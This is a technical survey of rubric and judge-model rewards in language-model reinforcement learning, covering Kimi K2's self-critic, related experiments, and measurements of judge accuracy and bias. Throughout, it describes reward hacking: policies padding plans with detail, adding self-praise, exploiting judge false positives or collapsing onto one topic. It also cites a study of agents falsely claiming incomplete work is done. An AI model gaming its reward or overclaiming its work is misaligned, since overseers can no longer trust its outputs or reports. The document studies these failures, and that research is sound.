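For maths, science and logic puzzles, the developers collected questions with known answers. They estimated each question's difficulty from how often the fine-tuned model solved it, and kept those of moderate difficulty because the policy learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard. Unit tests score the programming tasks. Some of these tasks come from bug reports and code changes on GitHub, and the developers' system can run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once.

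The remaining verifiable tasks depend partly or wholly on judges, so "verifiable" has a looser meaning here than in the definition of RLVR. In instruction following, a program checks constraints such as length, and a judge checks those that require understanding. An extra check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For example, if a prompt asks for a summary that a ten-year-old could follow, an answer full of jargon might end by saying that it uses only simple words, and a careless judge might take that sentence as evidence.

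The developers trained a separate judge model to score faithfulness. It reads an answer sentence by sentence and flags factual claims that nothing in the context supports. If K2 has read two news articles and adds a date that appears in neither, this judge should flag the sentence even if the date is correct. For safety, one model writes prompts designed to get around a target model's safeguards, the target answers, and a judge with a task-specific rubric decides whether the attack succeeded.

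The developers also used rubrics before reinforcement learning began. To teach K2 to use software tools, they simulated tasks and gave each one a rubric for success. A judge discarded the attempts that fell short, and K2 learned by imitating the rest. At this stage the developers used the rubrics only to select examples, not to reward K2 for high scores, so K2 had less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

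### The critic and its rubrics

For open-ended prompts, K2 writes the answers as the actor and judges them as the critic. Moonshot AI prepared it to be the critic during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates examples, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. Moonshot AI therefore still had to collect preferences despite using rubrics, and the critic's initial standard for a good answer came from those preferences.

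During reinforcement learning, the actor writes several answers to a prompt and the critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It uses rubrics of three kinds. The core rubrics express what the developers value in an assistant:

- Clarity and relevance: the answer is succinct, covers what the user wanted, avoids long lists unless the task needs them, and gives a single answer when the user expects a choice.
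- Conversational fluency and engagement: the answer keeps a natural dialogue going, offers relevant observations, asks follow-up questions sparingly and suits its tone to the occasion.
- Objective and grounded interaction: the answer stays on the substance of the request, without flattering the user or commenting on how odd or interesting the question is.

Two prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment, such as "Good question!", and the other forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how well it met the request. Both patterns are very easy for the policy to produce, and a judge may mistake them for quality. Moonshot AI's data team wrote the third kind of rubric for particular types of instruction, but the developers do not publish any of these.

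Contrary to the usual advice on writing criteria, each core rubric covers several qualities at once, and few of those have a yes-or-no answer. Pairwise grading reduces this problem because the critic only has to judge which of two answers is, for example, more fluent. It must still weigh qualities that conflict. An extra observation may make an answer more engaging but less succinct, and the developers publish no weights for such cases.

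None of the three core rubrics covers whether an answer is true, although the developers list factuality among the qualities that the reward should improve. The word "grounded" in the rubrics refers to tone and focus. Accuracy on open-ended prompts therefore has to come from the unpublished rubrics, the faithfulness judge, or the critic's existing knowledge.

The critic also has some freedom to depart from the rubrics. According to the Kimi Team, developers can make certain rubrics mandatory, but K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors". This may mean that K2 must obey the mandatory rubrics and can weigh only the others, or that it can weigh even the mandatory ones. Either way, nobody could work out a reward from the written criteria alone, which weakens one of the main attractions of rubrics, that they show what a score measures.

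### From six comparisons to an update

Suppose a user asks which of two cameras to buy for a walking holiday, and the actor writes four answers. A recommends one camera in a short paragraph. B makes the same recommendation at the end of a long list of specifications. C says that the choice depends on whether the user wants to film. D opens with "Great question!" and then recommends a camera. Four answers make six pairs. The critic prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D:

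| Answer | Comparisons won | Win share | Win share minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.17 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.17 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

Win shares are only one possibility, because the Kimi Team does not state how it turns the critic's rankings into rewards. It does give the formula that uses the rewards. For each prompt, training minimises the mean, over the K sampled answers, of

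(r − mean r − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

Here r is the answer's reward and mean r is the average over the K answers. The old probability is the one that the policy gave the answer when it wrote it, and the new probability is the one that the updated policy gives it. The bracket is zero when

new probability = old probability × exp((r − mean r) / τ)

With τ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the target probabilities for A, B, C and D are 2.7, 1.4, 0.72 and 0.37 times their old probabilities. A larger τ would bring all four ratios closer to 1, keeping the policy nearer to where it started.

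Unlike GRPO, this formula does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with absolute scores, near-ties would have little effect on the update. For example, scores of 0.84, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 would give +0.03 for the best answer and −0.01 for each of the others. But if the critic strictly ranks four nearly identical answers, their win shares are again 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the update is as large as it would be for four very different answers.

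A relative score also rewards the best of four bad answers. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled both cameras and none of the answers mentions the recall. Answer A would still get +0.5, and training would make it more likely. A judge that scored each answer alone could give all four zero, and then the prompt would not affect the update. The developers also could not use win shares to tell whether K2 was improving, because the mean in each group is always one half, however good the answers are.

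Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer, and the Kimi Team thought that outside reasoning tasks the benefits often did not justify the extra length. They therefore set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. The training software cuts off and penalizes any answer that exceeds the limit. The team reports that this made K2 considerably more concise, but gives no figures. A critic that rated longer answers higher could still push the policy towards the limit.

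For open-ended writing, the developers also mix hand-picked examples into the training so that K2 retains what it learned from them. They start with a high sampling temperature, which makes the actor's word choices more random, and lower it as training goes on. This gives the critic more varied answers to choose between early in training and makes the actor's writing more consistent later.

### Updating the critic on tasks with known answers

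A critic that never changes may become less reliable as the policy starts to write differently. The Kimi Team therefore keeps training the critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's own answers to the verifiable prompts. If K2 attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right three times, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 15 comparisons with a known winner. The team does not describe the format of its training examples, but pairs like these would suit a critic that compares answers.

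Kimi K2's developers expect the critic's better judgement on tasks with verifiable answers to carry over to subjective ones. Results for J1, a judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on pairs with a known winner, give mixed support for this, because the smaller version got better at predicting human preferences but the larger one hardly improved. K2 is larger than both, and nobody has published a test of its critic.

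These updates would not correct all of the critic's errors. Comparing thousands of right and wrong proofs teaches the critic to notice faulty steps, but training on maths problems will not correct what it gets wrong about medicine. The developers also do not say which verifiable prompts they use. If these include the faithfulness and safety tasks, some of the supposedly objective signal comes from other judges, and the critic could learn their mistakes.

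### Results on open-ended tasks

K2 did well on open-ended tests. Arena-Hard v2 uses a judge model to compare answers to difficult prompts, and these are the win rates that the Kimi Team reports:

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 54.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.9% | 59.3% |

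The developers call K2's results on hard prompts and creative writing state of the art, but their own figures show Claude Opus 4 five points ahead on hard prompts. K2's lead in creative writing is large, but it was scored by a judge model, and K2 was trained on writing graded by a judge model.

Votes by people are better evidence. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes. The developers also tested K2 on Chinese prompts from real users. It won 65 per cent of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o and lost 17 per cent, with similar results against Claude Sonnet 4. The developers do not say whether people or a model chose the winners. They keep the prompts private so that no model can train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

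These results don't isolate the effect of the rubric reward, because the Kimi Team reports no ablation comparing K2 with a version trained the same way without it. K2 also differs from its rivals in size, data and fine-tuning, any of which could explain its creative writing results. It is equally unclear how much the judges used in the verifiable tasks contributed. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to their source documents, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.3. But the developers modelled their faithfulness judge on that benchmark's evaluation method, so K2 had in effect trained for the test.

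### A preference for confident answers

The Kimi Team acknowledges in an appendix to the K2 report that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. It says this is because the rubrics reward a direct, decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation or an explanation, and the prescriptive rules forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

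The first reason comes from the published clarity rubric, which requires a single, well-defined answer whenever the user expects a choice. In the camera example, this counts against answer C, which said the choice depends on whether the user wants to film. If one camera is better for video and the other for photographs, C is the most accurate of the four answers, but the update makes the model less likely to give it.

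The second reason does not match the two printed rules, which forbid opening compliments and sentences that praise the answer but do not mention disclaimers or hedging. The developers may have used a longer list than they published, or the appendix may describe an earlier version. The February 2026 revision contains the same mismatch. This difference matters to anyone who copies the rubrics, because a ban on hedging would probably make a policy much more overconfident than a request for clear answers would.

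The evaluations do not show how strong the effect is. K2 correctly answered 31.0 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The Kimi Team does not report how many of the others K2 got wrong and how many it declined to answer. Those figures would provide a simple first check for overconfidence. The developers suggest that later versions of the rubrics could treat uncertainty more carefully.

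### Wider use in Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a successor to K2 that also handles images and video. Rules still supply the reward when a task has a checkable result, and the developers have added many such rules for images. When K2.5 counts objects, for example, its reward depends on how far its count is from the true number. For general tasks, the developers use what they now call generative reward models. They apply these to chat, coding agents, search agents, and agents that produce documents or other finished work.

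In these settings, the judge's grade supplements a verified reward. If a coding agent builds a web page, tests could confirm that the buttons work while the judge assesses how the page looks. The developers also want judges to assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, a suitable level of detail and strict instruction following. They stress that the judges give graded assessments instead of a pass or fail.

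K2.5's developers use several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, so that the policy cannot adapt to a single one. They do not publish these rubrics or report how much the variety helps. Their description of the reward models also doesn't make clear whether the policy is still the judge, as it was in K2.

The update formula has changed less than it appears to. Write L for log(new probability / old probability). If you expand K2's square and drop the part that does not depend on the new policy, minimising it is the same as maximising

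(r − mean r) × L − (τ/2) × L²

The first term raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards, and the second penalises large changes. K2.5's formula also has a reward term and a squared penalty, but applies them to individual tokens. It sets the reward term's gradient to zero for any token whose probability has moved outside a fixed range. The Kimi Team found this step essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

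The token budget changed because models trained under a rigid limit often could not use extra tokens when they later had more room to reason. The new scheme, called Toggle, alternates between phases with and without a budget. In the budget phase, a long answer loses its reward only if the policy already solves that problem often enough. On K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, Toggle shortened the output by 25 to 30 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Toggle derives each budget from the lengths of correct answers, so it does not apply directly to tasks graded only by a judge's opinion.

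### Self-written criteria against random rewards

Controlled experiments on smaller models provide some of the evidence that Moonshot AI's reports lack. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy can learn from criteria it wrote itself. In its method, RLCER, the policy solves maths problems and also writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate, frozen model marks which criteria each attempt meets, so the policy only partly grades itself.

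The software keeps a criterion only if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer exceeds 0.2 across the attempts at a problem. Suppose two of four attempts are right. If both of them and one wrong attempt meet a criterion, the correlation is 0.58, so the software keeps it. It would discard a criterion that only one right and one wrong attempt meet, because the correlation would be zero.

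The researchers first trained a policy on these criteria alone, with no direct reward for right answers. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose steadily. When they replaced the rubric reward with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy did not improve and fell suddenly around step 200. The gain therefore came from information in the criteria, not from the training procedure. But some of that information came from the known answers, which the software had used to choose the criteria.

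Adding the rubric reward to ordinary RLVR improved average scores slightly. Based on Sheng and colleagues' figures, the average gain across seven tests of maths, science, engineering and medicine was 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. On the medical questions, the larger policy scored 1.8 points lower than with RLVR alone.

The policy also earned a reward for writing criteria that passed the correlation test. With this reward, its criteria became more demanding, so its score on them fell during training. A version trained without the reward scored increasingly well on its own criteria but ended up less accurate. A policy's score on its own rubric can rise because the rubric has become too easy.

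The method cannot work in this form on creative writing, which has no known answers to correlate with. Sheng and colleagues trained only on maths, and they leave open whether self-written criteria help where nobody can check the answer. K2 relies on a similar transfer when it updates its critic on verifiable tasks and then uses it on open-ended ones.

### A research planner that a copy of itself grades

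Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to K2's in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to write research plans, which no program can check, and used a frozen copy of the same model to grade them. The model being trained and its grader therefore started with the same knowledge and blind spots.

The judge had extra information, though. A language model extracted a research goal, ten criteria for a good plan and a reference plan from each of about 6,900 published machine learning papers. The judge received all three, but the policy received only the goal. For each criterion, the judge also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail and avoiding unnecessary cost. The criterion counted as met only if that part broke none of them. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus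 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or had the wrong format. Because models of this size tend to grade leniently, the researchers had the judge list a plan's weaknesses before marking the criteria.

Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and the original model for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0 per cent of their assessments. (The paper's abstract gives this as 70 per cent of goals, which is a different measure.) Their average rating was 7.89 out of 10 for the trained model's plans and 7.31 for the original model's. Where all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 goals to 2. This is not stronger evidence than the 70 per cent figure, because the expected split would be about 34 to 3 if each expert independently had a 70 per cent probability of preferring the trained model.

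Experiments on a 4-billion-parameter policy help to separate the ingredients. Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped to select the criteria but did not grade plans during training, judged what share of the criteria the plans met:

| Training | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Graded by a copy of itself, 100 steps | 21.7% |
| Graded by the 30-billion-parameter model, 200 steps | 23.3% |
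| The same, without a KL penalty | 29.7% |
| Without a KL penalty, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Without a KL penalty, goal-specific criteria only | 19.8% |

The policy improved almost as much with a copy of itself as judge as with the larger judge, even though the larger judge also had twice as many training steps. The last two rows show that the goal-specific criteria and the general guidelines both mattered. These results are good evidence that a model can learn from its own grading when the judge has a detailed rubric and a reference answer. They are weaker evidence for K2's core rubrics, which are the same for every prompt and don't specify what a good answer to a particular prompt would contain.

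As the 30-billion-parameter policy trained, scores from the judge, a copy of the policy, kept rising, but from about step 120 Claude's scores no longer kept pace. Late in training, the policy's plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the judge's scores. They therefore used the version from step 100 for their main results.

Even with early stopping, the plans improved on cost and effort by the frozen copy's grades but got worse by Claude's. The experts, who saw only plans from step 100, agreed with Claude's grades. Their assessments favoured the trained model 72.5 per cent of the time for soundness and 77.1 per cent for meeting the stated requirements, but only 43.7 per cent for clarity and 36.4 per cent for feasibility.

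## How accurate the judges are

A judge makes mistakes even before a policy has learned to exploit them. Researchers measure these mistakes by comparing the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers with those of people or stronger models. Some judges are about as accurate as a trained human annotator, while others are barely more accurate than guessing.

### Five judges against a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared possible judges before using two of them for training. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the main policy, with about 14,000 medical and 22,000 science prompts and rubrics from the RubricHub collection. As a reference, they used a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which never supplied a training reward.

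For the comparison, the untrained policy answered 1,000 prompts from each field, and each judge marked every criterion as met or not met. The table compares their verdicts with the panel's majority vote, as percentages of all criteria:

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
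| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B almost never rejects a criterion that the panel accepts, but only because it approves nearly everything. If the panel rejected 70 per cent of the medical criteria, for example, this judge would have approved more than half of the rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini is a more practical concern because it is cheap and developers use it. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used it to supply the rewards in their experiments.

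Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores (a measure of overlap) for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which the researchers say is in the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, as high as the panel's members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The experts' verdicts therefore support ranking GPT-OSS-120B above GPT-4o-mini, but they are no evidence that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel's members agree with one another on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria, but some of that agreement may be shared error. The expert check used different rubrics and answers written by GPT-4 models, so it tests the panel's general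 competence rather than its accuracy on this policy's answers.

### Why false positives are the dangerous error

A single false positive can reverse an update. In the earlier medical example, answer A had the right diagnosis and little else, while B had the wrong diagnosis but named the right test in a headed list. Suppose the judge mistakenly credits B with the right diagnosis:

| Answer | True reward | True advantage | Reward with the error | Advantage with the error |
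|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | +0.16 | 0.667 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.583 | −0.16 | 1.0 | +0.88 |
| C | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +0.88 |
| D | 0.25 | −1.41 | 0.25 | −1.55 |

B's wrong diagnosis gets as much reinforcement as C's perfect answer, and the group's mean score rises from 0.625 to 0.729. This puts A below the mean, so training makes its correct diagnosis less likely, even though the judge graded A correctly.

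Like a false positive, a false negative can reinforce a wrong answer in a single update. If the judge had instead overlooked C's correct diagnosis, C's reward would have dropped to 0.583 and the mean to 0.521. B's reward would then have been above the mean, giving it an advantage of +0.39.

False positives tend to multiply during training, because the policy responds to them by writing more answers like B, which gives the judge more chances to repeat its mistake. False negatives tend to become rarer, because the policy writes fewer answers of the kind that the judge wrongly rejects and may find a wording that it accepts. Undeserved credit is also usually easier to get than deserved credit, because writing something that resembles a diagnosis takes less skill than finding the right one.

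If a judge instead makes the same false positive for every answer, that criterion has no effect on the update. For example, if it credited all four answers with the right diagnosis (the most important criterion), A and D would both score 0.667.

### Reports and coding sessions

Judges have more trouble when the evidence is scattered through a long text. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 single criteria with human labels. About two thirds of the cases concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing gives 50:

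| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges are almost as accurate as the human annotators, even though the comparison favours the annotators because the final labels started from theirs. The researchers had removed ambiguous criteria, about 6 per cent of the original rubrics, so judges would probably do worse on unfiltered rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B scores almost 12 points lower on coding sessions than on reports. A developer who chose it for its 92 per cent agreement on medical answers could find it less accurate when judging a coding agent.

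The judges made two main kinds of error. The first was counting a criterion as fully met on partial evidence. In an example based on a real case, a coding assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal a secret key. It refuses to reveal the key but tells the user about the instruction. The criterion is that the assistant avoids disclosing its instructions, and the judge marks it as met because the assistant refused to reveal the key. The second kind of error was adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as a particular wording.

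Strong judges often fail on different cases. On average, only 16 per cent of the errors on reports and 21 per cent of those on coding sessions overlapped between Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. This is a good reason to combine different models, since a second model can correct mistakes that the first would repeat however many times it voted. Most of the benefit of repeated votes by the same judge came within the first three to five.

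The length of the material also affects whether it is worth grading each criterion in a separate call. Mahmoud and colleagues grade a whole rubric in one call. When they tried separate calls on medical answers, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. For research reports, Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects. But for coding sessions, putting four or five criteria in one call made every judge they tested less accurate, often by more than ten points.

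They also tried telling the judge to count a criterion as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding sessions, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a later Moonshot AI model, by 9.2. On reports, it lowered both scores. These tests used only a fifth of the cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same prompt can evidently improve one judge and make another too strict.

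### Order, length and the judge's own writing

Some errors follow a pattern unrelated to the criterion, such as favoring an answer because of the order in which the answers appear. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this order bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench by showing every pair of answers in both orders. A judge without the bias would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen3-8B by 19.2. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, so newer and larger models can still have the bias.

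The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found only about 4 to 5 points of bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. But for pairs of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which reversing the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such cases and also chose the second summary in most of them.

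According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Answers are usually close in quality during training because all the answers in a group come from one policy. J1's strict reward reduces this bias, and pointwise grading avoids it.

Length bias seems to have become much weaker. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with the strong effects reported in 2023. But a correlation over all pairs could miss a bias that affects only near-ties, and the test used existing answers, which no policy had lengthened to raise the judge's scores. In Goel and colleagues' experiment on research plans, superfluous detail still appeared to raise the judge's scores.

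A judge may also favour its own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria prevent this. They turned the instructions in IFEval and the unit tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, into criteria whose true verdicts a program can determine. They then computed

self-preference ratio = false positive rate on the judge's own answers / average false positive rate on unrelated models' answers

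The false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met. Self-preference is measured by dividing a judge's rate on its own outputs by its rate on other models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97 per cent of its verdicts were right. It made few mistakes on other models' code, so even a modest number on its own code produces a large ratio. GPT-5 could also wrongly pass its own code without recognising its style, because if it misunderstood a problem when writing the program, it may well misunderstand it in the same way when judging.

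On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria with negative weights were especially vulnerable. Not every judge favored itself there, though. Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers, with a ratio of 0.71. On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Hiding who wrote an answer may not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical answers and found that telling them who wrote each answer slightly reduced their self-preference. Seven of the eight still showed the bias without the rubric.

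When a policy grades itself, as Kimi K2 does, all the answers in a group are the judge's own, so a self-preference bonus given equally to all of them cancels out. Misunderstandings shared by the policy and the judge don't cancel out, because they affect only some of the answers. If the judge is a different model, its preference for its own kind of writing can gradually push the policy towards that style.

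### The same question asked twice

Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times, with the sampling temperature set to zero, which should make the output as repeatable as possible. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the pairs. On the other ten, two runs picked at random disagreed about a third of the time.

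A judge's verdicts on individual prompts can change between identical runs even when the average score barely moves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an identical rerun of Arena-Hard changed 21.2 per cent of the outcomes for individual prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models in that test were closely matched, so most comparisons would be more stable. These changes matter little for ranking two models, but they matter more in training because every verdict is used in an update.

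Other judges are more consistent, especially on narrower questions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete pieces of work eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed the work was complete. It gave the same answer all eight times for 91 per cent of them. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged one criterion at a time, and its verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2 per cent of criteria.

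According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needs 11 trials on average to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. But the 50 trials could share a bias. Norman and colleagues found that the two judges with the strongest order bias, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95.

*JudgeSense* (2026) reports that asking the same question in different words made 25 judges less consistent on all four tasks, even after accounting for how often each judge contradicts itself on identical wording. Consistency fell most when judges had to grade on a scale.

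### Benchmark scores and training results

Several benchmarks summarise a judge's accuracy in one number. Norman and colleagues ran their judges on three of them in March and April 2026. MT-Bench uses human preferences and JudgeBench uses objectively correct answers, while RewardBench mixes several kinds of pairs. These are the percentages of verdicts that match the benchmark's label, leaving out ties:

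| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 | 95.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 85.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9 | 67.6 | 83.1 |

GPT-4o-mini is only 4 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench but 29 points behind on JudgeBench, so a judge can predict people's preferences fairly well and still be poor at recognising correct answers. Accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Llama 3.3 70B scores 66.4 on JudgeBench here, but Whitehouse and colleagues reported 48.6 because they required the right verdict with the two answers shown in both orders.

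Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement flatters judges, since guessing already produces some of it. They prefer Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on MT-Bench is 84.9 per cent, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.51. With two equally common labels, that correction would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out.

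Evidence that benchmark scores predict training results is weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily train policies that scored better on Arena-Hard. It suggests that once scores exceed 90, small differences matter little and resistance to reward hacking matters more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to gain reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

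*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the improvement of the policies trained on them. Accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted improvement much better. The study measured improvement with another reward model, so it does not directly show what people would have preferred.

Assessing a generative reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts may better predict how well the policy trained with it will perform. In *R-Align* (2026), judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the later performance of their policies, while a score that also took the judges' rationales into account had a correlation of 0.95. However, the judges' accuracies all lay between 73 and 76 per cent, and over such a narrow range even a useful measure would predict little. The result fits Wang and colleagues'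 finding that rewarding sound critiques improved the trained policy more than the judge's accuracy suggested.

Given this evidence, developers should test a judge on the policy's answers to the training prompts, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. They can use a public leaderboard to rule out a very weak judge, but not to identify the best one for a particular run.

### When a judge replaces an exact check

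A more direct test is to train a policy with a judge on tasks that a program can check, and use the program only to measure the result. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific, October 2026) does this with a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning. The judge is given a prompt and one answer, and estimates the probability that the answer comes from a set of reference answers rather than from the policy. It has no rubric for quality.

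The reward is the probability the judge assigns to an answer being a reference, so a probability of 80 per cent gives a reward of 0.8. GRPO trains the policy to raise this number, while the judge keeps training to distinguish the policy's latest answers from the references. At first, the judge may rely on superficial clues such as formatting. Once the policy has copied those, the judge has to use deeper differences, such as whether the answer is right. If the judge becomes too good at telling the two apart, the software skips some of the judge's updates so that the policy can still learn from the reward.

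The three checkable tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression that reaches a target, and deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the expressions, where it gives the average reward and a readable but failing answer earns 20:

| Training method | Multiplication | Expressions | Formulas |
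|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Exact reward | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Exact reward × judge's score | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| Judge only, smaller judge | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Judge only, larger judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

The larger judge matched the exact reward to within the margin of error on the first two tasks. On the third, it clearly beat the exact reward, but imitating the references worked better than either.

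An all-or-nothing reward is also a weak baseline there. When every answer in a group is wrong, it gives the policy nothing to learn from, whereas the judge can still rate a nearly correct formula above the others. A program could have given partial credit by counting the wrong atoms, but the researchers used that count only to monitor training.

The judge's success depended on favourable conditions. It had between 15,000 and 20,000 reference answers per task, all or nearly all of them correct. It kept learning as the policy changed, and training with a judge alone ran longer than training with exact rewards. On expressions and formulas, the larger judge had 32 billion parameters, while the policies had 1.7 and 8 billion. The answers were short and left little room for style. For two of the tasks, the judge's instructions also hinted at or stated what made a reference answer correct.

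The experiment therefore doesn't show that a judge can work without known answers. For multiplication and formulas, a program can check each answer exactly by comparing it with its reference, so the judge learned indirectly from the same information. The experiment also provides little evidence about frozen judges with rubrics, which most of the projects described so far use.

The researchers tried a frozen judge on a task without an exact check, in which the policy wrote abstracts meant to resemble those in a collection of biomedical papers. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each generated abstract with a real one and labeled one of the two as real. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics remained varied. The two judges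 also differed in size and in the form of their rewards, so continued learning may not be the only cause of the difference.

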